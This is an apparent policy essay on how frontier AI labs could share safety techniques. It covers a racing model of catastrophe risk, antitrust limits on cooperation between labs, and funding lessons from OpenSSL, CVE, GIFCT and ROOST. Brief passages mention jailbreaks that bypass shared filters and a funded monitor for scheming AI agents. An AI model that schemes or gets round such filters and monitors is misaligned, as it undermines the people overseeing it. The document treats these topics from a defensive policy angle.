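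Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools in the same month that the two companies published their safety evaluations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. OpenAI's programmers had allegedly breached Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models.

The two companies came close to repeating the exercise, but there is no public sign that they did. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed the plan in 2026, and Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* summarised the terms. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. The deal reached the contract stage and was then "abandoned for unknown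 reasons", according to a podcast that Ehsan quotes.

Ehsan, a commentator, guesses at several possible reasons, including trade secrets, liability and distillation, the use of one model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. The draft terms partly addressed trade secrets and distillation, since the companies would have tested only models already on sale and could not have kept the data. Liability is harder to remove by contract, because a lab that takes part may receive a warning that a court can later read. A lab can avoid creating that record by staying out, so Ehsan thinks such testing will not last unless it is compulsory for everyone.

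### Whether better safety makes labs race faster

In the contribution game, a shared technique lowers risk by a fixed amount. But labs with better safety techniques might develop AI faster, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which they do.

In Gan's model, three labs race through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future value of all three. If they survive, a lab that reaches the end of the period earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

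At any moment, the rate of danger at a lab is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger of having a model as capable as the current one, k is the danger added by each step to a stronger model, "speed" is the pace of those steps, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. With the numbers Gan uses, a year of safety research adds 1.03 to S and so cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Going slower therefore helps by giving safety research more time, although it also means spending longer with each dangerous model.

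A lab slows down only while the danger it avoids by waiting another month outweighs what it loses by arriving later. Gan calculates that three racing labs stop slowing down when an extra month would reduce cumulative danger by less than 8.3 percentage points. Of this threshold, 7.5 points come from competition for the prize, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates, and 0.25 from the ordinary preference for earlier profits. If one rule set the same pace for all three labs, the threshold would be 0.25 points.

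If safety research becomes more productive, less danger remains and an extra month of waiting removes less of it. Each lab then has less reason to wait and spends more on capability. The table compares the risk of catastrophe at the labs' old pace with the risk after they speed up.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at the old pace | Computing power spent on capability after labs respond | Risk after labs respond | Share of the safety gain lost |
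|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | n/a |
| 1.25 times baseline | 63.0% | 61.3% | 66.1% | 26% |
| 1.5 times baseline | 51.1% | 78.1% | 59.1% | 34% |
| 2 times baseline | 31.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 44.0% | 29% |

Gan does not model a library, but a good one would have a similar effect because it would make each lab's safety work more effective. On these numbers, racing would cancel between a quarter and a third of the benefit, but risk would still fall in every case. This is a reason to expect less from sharing, but not to hold techniques back.

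The exact shares deserve little weight. The 75 percent risk and the 18-month takeoff come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls the numbers illustrative. He also chose the strength of the contest so that labs devote half their computing power to capability research, rather than estimating it from real labs' behavior. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, no strength of contest produces that half share. Median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, although Gan argues that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

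Several features of real companies could shrink the effect. Labs in the model lose no revenue when they take computing power away from customers, so speeding up costs them less than it would cost a real lab. They also choose one pace for the whole period, whereas a real lab can react to a rival's progress or a frightening test result. A lab already working as fast as its chips allow could not speed up, and a lab that ignores catastrophic risk would not, because it never slowed down out of caution.

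A limit on pace would preserve more of the benefit. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety research from 5 to 25 percent, the risk among racing labs falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same share and a common rule on pace, the risk is 4.1 percent. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 doesn't limit pace.

Gan's model also suggests that techniques that improve capability would be less of a worry if every lab published all its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. A library that occasionally releases a method that improves capability would fall far short of full and immediate publication, so a lab still has reason to be cautious about sharing such methods.

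Sharing can raise risk in a simpler way that Gan's model leaves out. If every developer uses the same filter, one bypass may work on all their systems. Labs may also cut their own research because they expect someone else to do it, which leaves fewer people looking for flaws. A library can reduce this danger by keeping several different defences for each problem and recording which developers use each one, so the maintainer knows whom to warn when one fails.

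## What competition law allows labs to agree on

Labs that want to share safety techniques also have to comply with competition law (antitrust law in the United States), which limits the agreements rival companies can make. They have a good deal of freedom to build a library together, but much less to agree on when to release a model or how much safety is enough.

### The basic rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, because almost any contract restrains trade a little. An unwritten understanding reached at a meeting can count as an agreement. A lab that decides on its own to do what such an agreement would require does not break section 1.

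US courts condemn some agreements outright, or *per se*, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Good intentions are no defence. If two labs set a minimum price for their safest models so that both could afford more safety research, a court could still condemn the agreement, as Felstead points out. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

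Safety counts for less in that comparison than one might expect. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had stopped its members from competing on price, which the society argued led to unsafe work. The Court called that argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the basic policy of competition law, according to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020).

One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling may prevent courts and agencies from weighing safety gains against lost competition. A lab defending a shared filter would therefore have a stronger case if it could show that the filter improves the product, for example by blocking fewer harmless questions.

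The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the Sherman Act. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and private plaintiffs who win can normally collect three times their losses.

The EU counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition, including those that limit technical development. If an agreement's object is to restrict competition, the European Commission does not have to prove any effect. Companies can still defend an agreement by showing that it promotes progress, benefits consumers, restricts no more than necessary and preserves substantial competition. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

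### From publishing a method to delaying a release

These rules put the things labs might do together in roughly the following order.

| Activity | Legal risk | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a method | Very low if a lab decides alone | An understanding that nobody will go beyond the published method |
| Sharing test results | Low for models already on sale | Results for unreleased models that reveal launch dates or new features |
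| Pooling computing for safety research | Low to moderate | Terms that limit each lab's own research or reveal its costs |
| Adopting a common standard | Moderate | A promise to do no more than the standard requires, or rules that shut out a rival |
| Agreeing to delay a release | High | A binding promise between rivals, even for a good reason |

Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most joint testing and sharing of incident reports under the rule of reason. But in early 2026 the US agencies were still focusing on companies that share competitively sensitive information, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's newsletter *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Engineers who meet to compare filters should therefore not discuss prices or launch dates.

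Delays are riskier because a court could see them as limits on output. Felstead examines a 2023 proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it. Other labs would pause similar work until adequate precautions were in place. The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange this:

- If each lab decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk.
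- If the labs sign a contract with one another, a court may well condemn it outright.
- If each lab signs only with the same outside auditor, one lab's failed test still stops its rivals. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests would give the labs an arguable case for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, labs that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

OpenAI's charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without some kind of agreement, so Felstead thinks carrying out the promise could raise antitrust problems.

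On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down and suggesting that the government issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, publicly responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make their subscriptions less valuable.

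*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on executives' public statements. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They even cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. To win, they must prove that the executives made an agreement and did not merely hold the same opinion. The suit still gives other labs a reason to be careful about asking in public whether a plan is legal.

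### Four cases of cooperation gone wrong

In 1955 American carmakers agreed to share their pollution-control patents royalty-free, much as labs would share techniques in a library. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had used their cooperation to avoid competing over cleaner cars and had agreed to introduce the controls only on common dates.

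According to the department, the carmakers agreed in 1964 to try to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models, although they could have fitted them to the 1966 models. California then approved devices from outside suppliers, and the carmakers fitted their own controls to the 1966 models after all.

The carmakers settled later in 1969 through a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. They admitted no wrongdoing. The decree prohibited them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and limited their exchange of confidential technical information. It also required them to license the shared patents for free to anyone who applied.

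A library would therefore be legally safer if each lab could adopt a technique whenever it liked and advertise that it had. Its members should also avoid joint claims to lawmakers about what is technically possible. California had an alternative only because companies outside the pact were working on the same problem.

The German case concerned AdBlue, a urea solution that helps remove nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings at which they agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. The European Commission found that these agreements assured each company that its rivals would not clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

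In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The decision was the Commission's first in a cartel case based solely on a restriction of technical development, with no price-fixing.

The Commission also told the carmakers that they could standardise the opening of the AdBlue tank, discuss the quality of the fluid and develop dosing software together. By analogy, labs can share a filter's code and agree on how to report its results. They should not agree to stop improving it once it catches 95 percent of dangerous requests. A minimum standard is much less of a problem if every lab remains free to exceed it.

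Hydrolevel, a small American manufacturer, sold a device with a built-in time delay that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of its dominant competitor, McDonnell & Miller, sat on the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the boiler code for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In 1971 he and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a question to ASME about such delays. The chairman then prepared the answer, which ASME sent out on its letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the answer to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe, and Hydrolevel lost business.

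In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable because its volunteers had appeared to act with its authority, even though the society had neither approved the scheme nor profited from it. A library runs the same risk when it marks a technique as unreliable or withdraws it. Since the library cannot rely on its volunteers' good faith, people who work for a competitor should not write that judgment, and the technique's developer needs a way to appeal.

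Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, tried to influence the vote on a standard. Conduit is the tubing that protects electrical wires. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was due to vote on allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change. Allied Tube recruited 155 of them, including employees, sales agents and the wife of a national sales director. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

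The steel companies had technically followed the association's rules, and Allied Tube argued that the vote was a form of lobbying. US antitrust law generally lets companies ask a government for rules that hurt their rivals. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to extend that protection to a company that helps decide a private association's standard and has a financial interest in the outcome, at least for the standard's direct effect on the market.

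A library may therefore need to do more than follow its own voting rules. It needs limits on how many votes one interest can hold, and it should publish the evidence behind each decision. The Frontier Model Forum would be especially open to legal challenge if it approved entries itself, because representatives of its six members sit on its board. If the board rejected an outside lab's technique, the lab could argue that competitors had made the decision for their own benefit.

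### What existing protections cover

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research and testing in the United States. Courts must apply the rule of reason to companies that carry out such work under a contract. If the companies also notify the government, a plaintiff who wins can recover only the actual loss, not three times that amount. Labs that designed a jailbreak test together would probably qualify. But the Act does not cover agreements that restrict the sale of products or divide a market, so it would probably not protect labs that agreed to delay a release. It also excludes exchanges of price and cost information that the project does not reasonably need.

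The need for a contract is another limitation. AI safety research often moves too fast for formal contracts, according to an article on the law and policy site Just Security.

Since 2004, similar protection has covered organisations that develop standards, provided they have open and balanced procedures and a way to appeal. It does not cover the companies that take part, so it could limit damages against a body like ASME but not against a manufacturer like McDonnell & Miller. INCITS, the accredited committee working on a standard for frontier AI risk, probably qualifies, but the Frontier Model Forum probably does not, because it admits only companies that develop or deploy frontier models.

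The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts some information sharing from antitrust law. Companies may exchange details of cyber threats and defences, so a lab could warn its rivals about hackers trying to steal a model. The exemption may not cover sharing a jailbreak that extracts instructions for a weapon, since such a jailbreak need not threaten a computer system or its data. Congress set the law to expire in September 2025 but has since extended it.

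Labs can also ask the Justice Department for a *business review* of a plan. The department may reply that it does not presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even after a favourable answer, the department can change its mind and private plaintiffs can sue. According to Just Security, these reviews often take months.

In the EU, a 2023 regulation exempts many joint research agreements between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25 percent. The leading labs could easily exceed that share in some markets. The Commission's guidelines from the same year are more useful for a library. Under these, a standard will not normally restrict competition if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. A public library with open contributions could meet all four conditions. A library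 that only its contributors could read would have more trouble meeting them, although it would give labs a stronger incentive to take part.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

In 2024 Anthropic asked for official guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation US antitrust law already permits. Felstead supports the request and proposes several ways to give labs more certainty. Congress could amend the joint-research law to allow time-limited, reviewable pauses in development in response to specific dangers. It could also create an exemption for sharing information about frontier AI risks, modelled on the one for cybersecurity. Without waiting for Congress, the Justice Department and the FTC could publish guidelines with a *safe harbour*, a defined set of activities they would treat as lawful, or encourage labs to request business reviews.

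The agencies' general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, issued in 2000, presumed most collaborations lawful if the partners held no more than 20 percent of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could compete with a joint research project. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they no longer provided "reliable guidance to the public", according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

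Several groups have suggested what a replacement should contain. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* would restore the 20 percent threshold and add a 25 percent threshold for research. But Felstead thinks limits based on market share would probably not help frontier labs. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wants a safe harbour specifically for AI safety and cybersecurity work, which would suit a library better.

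Congress has also considered a narrow exemption. In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would let companies share information about AI security threats and coordinate their responses. According to a summary from Schiff's office (2026), companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action and prove that they qualified for the exemption. Price-fixing, market division and boycotts would remain illegal. Google was among the bill's supporters.

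A related proposal, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would separately exempt exchanges of information and efforts to reduce security risks through delay. This could give labs some protection for delay, the activity with the greatest legal risk. The proposal would add less protection for an ordinary library entry, which the rule of reason probably already allows.

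In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. When the four subscribers sued in September, their lawyers could still say that Congress had enacted no such exemption.

### Where the authorities stand

The Trump administration has shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. Three days after Amodei's essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulations would keep out new competitors. Godoy (2026) noted in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion. But a Law360 headline from the following month, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid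 'Moat-Digging'*, suggests that the wider administration agrees with him. The companies wanted the exemption to coordinate a slowdown, so the administration would not necessarily oppose sharing methods.

The European Commission does not seem to have issued guidance specifically on AI safety cooperation. Labs in the EU have to rely on its general guidelines and on precedents such as the AdBlue case, although they can ask the Commission for informal guidance on new questions.

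### Whether fear of the law is justified

Felstead argues that uncertainty can deter labs from cooperation that a court would uphold, since an investigation costs money and damages a company's reputation even if it leads to no penalty. Private lawsuits add to the risk, and agency guidelines cannot prevent them. A cautious company lawyer could therefore advise against a lawful meeting because the company gains little from it and could spend years in court.

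Other lawyers see more room for cooperation. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) argues that labs can do more collective safety work under current law than the debate over a waiver suggests. Most experts on the Chamber of Commerce panel opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One warned of a "long history" of industries using safety to justify standards that restrict competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

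The evidence suggests that fear of competition law is overstated for the library. Labs have published methods, tested each other's models and signed an information-sharing agreement through the Forum without an exemption. The fear is more reasonable when labs discuss a joint delay, and the public argument about a waiver has mostly been about such delays.

A lab that thinks antitrust law prevents it from contributing to a library could ask the Justice Department for a business review of its plan. Felstead found no legal barrier to asking, but when he wrote in 2025, no frontier lab appeared to have done so. He suggests that labs may worry about getting no clear answer and attracting an investigation. Some may also find the uncertainty convenient.

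## Paying for a shared library and keeping it current

Labs that are free to share safety techniques still have to pay for the library that holds them. In the contribution game, writing up a technique had a one-time cost of 3 units. A real entry also needs people to keep testing it against new models, answering reports of failures and removing advice that no longer works. Cybersecurity companies have depended on shared resources of this kind since the 1990s. Their experience suggests that most users of a free resource pay for its upkeep only after something has gone badly wrong.

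### OpenSSL before Heartbleed

OpenSSL, first released in 1998, is free code that encrypts internet traffic. By 2014, banks, web servers and Android phones relied on it. In an April 2014 post that Zeus News reproduces, Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project, wrote that it typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. ACM Queue estimated that this would buy roughly 20 hours a year of a good programmer's time to maintain more than half a million lines of code.

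The project earned the rest of its income from support contracts and from consulting at $250 an hour, and never took in more than $1 million in a year. Customers almost always paid for features they wanted rather than for code review or general maintenance. Marquess counted one full-time developer and about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody had time to work on. The code was neglected. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) describes almost 1,500 unresolved issues, no policy for handling security flaws, and continued support for a version from 2005.

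On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in an OpenSSL feature that lets two computers check that their connection is still active. One computer sends a short message, states its length and asks for it back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length. An attacker could send one word, claim it was thousands of characters long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, including passwords and the private keys that protect a site's traffic. Walden cites an estimate that between 24 and 55 percent of popular encrypted websites were exposed.

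The faulty code had been public for two years. An experienced programmer wrote it, OpenSSL's team reviewed it, and large companies with their own security staff used it without reporting the mistake. Marquess thought the mystery was why such mistakes did not happen more often. A public library of AI safety techniques could fail the same way if every lab assumed another lab had checked the entries.

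### The rescue and its results

In the week after the news broke, about 200 people gave OpenSSL a total of some $9,000. On 24 April, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen firms, including Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in total, to be spread over several projects. "We should have done this three years ago," the foundation's director, Jim Zemlin, told Ars Technica.

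Five more companies had joined by the end of May, according to the Linux Foundation (2014). Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014) reported a total of $5.4 million by then, which equals what eighteen companies would pay at the minimum rate. Each contributor got a seat on the steering committee, eWeek reported, and outside experts sat on an advisory board.

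The initiative paid two full-time OpenSSL developers for three years and commissioned a security audit. Donations paid for two more developers. The team drafted its main policies at an in-person meeting, its first in 15 years according to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*. Walden measured how the project changed.

| Measure | Before Heartbleed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
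| Code changes per month | About 46 | About 169 |
| People who contributed code | 51 in 16 years | 554 in under 6 years |
| Automated unit tests | 42 | 152 by 2019 |
| Security flaws reported per year | 4 | 30 in 2014–16, then 7 in 2017–19 |
| Average severity of those flaws (out of 10) | 5.6 | 5.3, then 4.2 |

The jump in reported flaws was good news because the team was mostly finding old mistakes. Only five of the 91 flaws from 2014 to 2016 were in code written since Heartbleed. Walden concludes that a short list of known flaws may just mean that nobody is looking for them. Likewise, a library entry with no reported failures may describe a filter that nobody has seriously attacked.

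Walden studied a single project, and Heartbleed brought it both attention and money, so the figures don't show the separate effect of each. Attention alone would probably not have been enough, because about 60 percent of the new contributors made only one change, and somebody had to review what they sent in.

The initiative's support was also short-term, according to OpenSSL (2023), which found corporate sponsorship too small and unstable to pay for any hires. Since 2020, the project's money has come mainly from support contracts. Companies buy them to get technical help, to keep old versions running, or to put their own brand on a government security certificate that OpenSSL holds. By August 2023, just over 70 contracts paid for eight full-time consultants, compared with the at least six that Marquess had asked for in 2014.

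### From one rescue to a standing fund

In August 2020 the initiative's work moved into a new body, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), whose founding board members included GitHub and Google. The Linux Foundation's *Technology and Enterprise Leaders Combine Efforts to Improve Open Source Security* (2020) presented it as a way to bring scattered industry projects together. Pledges of $10 million followed in 2021 (Linux Foundation, *Open Source Security Foundation Raises $10 Million in New Commitments*) and $30 million in 2022 (Flynn, 2022, *Big Tech Companies Pledge $30M to Bolster Open Source Software Security*).

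The Linux Foundation (2026) announced that Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave another $12.5 million in March 2026. OpenSSF manages that money with Alpha-Omega, a sister fund that has made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million. These sums are far larger than any OpenSSL received before 2014, but they arrive in bursts and the amount of work has also grown.

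AI models now find security flaws faster than maintainers can handle them. OpenSSL's team told Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, that its security inbox went from about nine messages a month to about 70. If each message takes one working day to check, nine take up less than half of one person's month, while 70 need more than three people. The maker of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 because so many were worthless and machine-written. Reports have since become more accurate, which helps security but doesn't reduce the number to check. When the foundation announced the $12.5 million, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, warned that grants alone would not solve the problem.

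A safety library is likely to face the same flood of reports. A lab could use its own models to attack every filter in the catalogue, and the library would need staff to tell real bypasses from duplicates and false alarms.

### The CVE list and its single funder

Security teams also need a common way to refer to flaws. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE, is a public list that gives each known software flaw its own number. The Heartbleed bug, for example, is CVE-2014-0160. With that number, a bank in Lagos and a software company in Seattle can be sure they are discussing the same bug.

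MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, operates the list and shares the writing of entries with hundreds of other organisations. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, more than 530 numbering authorities, including software makers and security firms, assign numbers for the products or research they cover. DiMolfetta also reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA is the only federal sponsor, so the money for the central operation comes from a single agency.

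In April 2025 MITRE warned that its funding for the CVE program was about to run out. CISA's $57.8 million contract was due to expire on 16 April, and the agency extended it at the last moment by 11 months, to March 2026, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. A CISA official later called the episode a "workflow issue" and said that nobody had meant to stop paying, according to CPO Magazine. That is plausible but not very reassuring, because it means paperwork in one office nearly interrupted a service that security teams all over the world depend on.

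Members of CVE's board created a CVE Foundation to end the programme's dependence on one government. The EU launched its own database, and private firms reserved blocks of CVE numbers, according to a summary of CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*. Such alternatives are useful in an emergency, but if several lists number the same flaw differently, security teams lose the common reference that made CVE valuable.

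The CVE programme is no longer in immediate danger of losing its funding. CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract to remove its expiry date, and the programme reportedly now has a protected line in CISA's budget, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). Even CVE's board members have apparently not seen the contract's terms. In June, DiMolfetta's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) described an attempt to write CISA's role into law, but it did not reach a vote in the House that summer. CISA officials had cautioned that rigid legal rules could make the programme harder to adapt.

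The list also has trouble with quality. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that contributors had published more than 67,000 entries in 2026 by mid-September, with 96,000 forecast by the end of the year. CISA responded with a plan to improve the records. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were sceptical, partly because the agency had not released the baseline figures needed to measure improvement.

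A single funder can unintentionally damage a shared resource by being late with a contract or by keeping terms secret from the people who run the resource and need to know them. CISA has ruled out privatising CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities, and wants the data to stay free. The list could keep a public sponsor while also having several others and a reserve large enough to cover a delayed payment.

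### GIFCT and the problem of hidden entries

Some of the companies that now build frontier models have shared a safety resource for a decade. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a joint database for recognising terrorist images and videos. The next year the four companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which took over the database.

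The database holds hashes, which are digital fingerprints computed from files. A member that finds a recruitment video adds its hash to the database but does not share the video. Other members compare new uploads with the stored hashes, and each company decides whether to remove a match. This approach is cheap and fast, and it largely lets each platform apply its own rules.

The dispute is over what belongs on the list. At first the companies concentrated on groups under UN sanctions, most of them Islamist. After a white supremacist livestreamed an attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, GIFCT began to include attackers' footage of their own crimes. In 2021 it added attackers' manifestos. Each addition is easy to defend, but the companies made the decisions, while governments and civil-society groups advised.

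Nobody can tell from a hash what the original showed. Human Rights Watch and other groups complained to GIFCT in 2020 about how little outsiders could check. They worried, for example, about videos that document war crimes, since a human-rights group and a terrorist group may post the same footage for opposite reasons. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek called such arrangements "content cartels" because one company's mistake can spread to all of them while none has to answer for it. GIFCT publishes totals for each type of content, but readers cannot work out from these how many entries are wrong.

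The companies have a reasonable case for keeping the database secret, because terrorists could use an open one to test whether an edited video would evade detection. A safety library would face the same problem with its list of forbidden biology questions. Trusted auditors could check a random sample of the hidden entries against the written criteria and publish the error rate without releasing any entries.

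### ROOST and open tools

Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) is a non-profit that develops and maintains free, open-source safety tools, with child safety as an early priority. It started at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 with more than $27 million for its first four years. Its founding backers included Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox, as well as philanthropies such as the Knight Foundation.

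Discord contributed the code for Osprey, a system that lets a platform write rules for spotting abuse and investigate what those rules catch. OpenAI worked with ROOST on gpt-oss-safeguard, two downloadable models released in October 2025 that sort text by a policy the user supplies. A small platform can read and change that policy and see why a model flagged a message, none of which is possible with a hash alone.

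ROOST is probably the closest thing to a library of working AI safety tools, although it mostly serves online platforms rather than companies that train frontier models. Its starting budget is nearly $7 million a year, compared with the Frontier Model Forum's operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year. But ROOST's initial funding covers only four years, so around 2029 it could be in the same position as OpenSSL when the Core Infrastructure Initiative stopped paying.

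### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies and several donors set up the AI Safety Fund to pay for research. The Forum now describes it as a $12 million initiative. The donors were Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philanthropies Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, a non-profit called the Meridian Institute initially ran the fund independently.

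The AI Safety Fund's first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. Its second, in late 2025, gave over $5.2 million to 11, chosen from more than 100 proposals. Judging by the project titles in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, about seven of those 11 projects measure dangers or test defences. Three would build something that might protect people directly: a monitor for scheming AI agents, a detector for disguised biological threats, and a method for overseeing networks of agents. Funding new research is valuable, but neither round was meant to keep a finished technique up to date.

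Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. The grants are now managed by the association that the fund's corporate donors belong to, not by an independent administrator. In *AI Safety Fund*, the Forum promises to spend the rest of the money on "narrowly-scoped research projects", and as of August 2026 it listed no third round there. The Forum says in its annual letter that it has already allocated more than $10 million, so less than $2 million probably remains.

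Lack of money does not explain the AI Safety Fund's small size. In March 2026, five of the Forum's six members, all but Meta, backed $12.5 million in funding for open-source security. That is more than the fund has raised since 2023, including contributions from philanthropists.

### Who should pay

A library could draw on several sources, each with a different weakness.

| Source | Stability | Independence from labs | Speed |
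|---|---|---|---|
| Member dues | Fair while members stay | Low if those who pay also approve entries | Fast |
| Levy on revenue | High if a law requires it | Fairly high if labs cannot withhold it | Slow to start |
| Levy on computing | Uneven, since large training runs come and go | The same | Slower, because someone must verify the figures |
| Philanthropy | Low, since grants end | Usually high, but donors may own shares in labs | Fast |
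| Public money | Depends on budgets and contracts | High, with some exposure to politics | Usually slow |

The Frontier Model Forum asks its members for a three-year commitment, the same length as the pledges to the Core Infrastructure Initiative. That is long enough to hire someone, but it guarantees nothing after the third year.

A levy on revenue spreads the cost more fairly than equal dues. Suppose a library costs $10 million a year and three labs have revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion and $1 billion. Under equal dues, each lab would pay about $3.3 million, which is about 0.33 percent of the smallest lab's revenue. Under a levy of about 0.011 percent, the smallest lab would pay $110,000 and the largest $6.6 million. But the largest lab would then supply two thirds of the budget, and if the levy were voluntary, the library would again depend on a single funder.

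A levy on computing would charge labs for the size of their training runs, so it would track the development of powerful models more closely than a levy on sales would. It would also apply to a lab that has trained a dangerous model but not yet sold anything. But labs keep their computing figures secret, and better methods let them train an equally capable model with less computing, which would lower the levy without necessarily making the model less dangerous.

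Philanthropists can act quickly and pay for work that no lab wants, but some have financial ties to the labs. Tallinn, for instance, led an early investment round in Anthropic. Public money avoids that conflict and can support a free resource for decades, as it has with CVE, despite occasional scares over funding.

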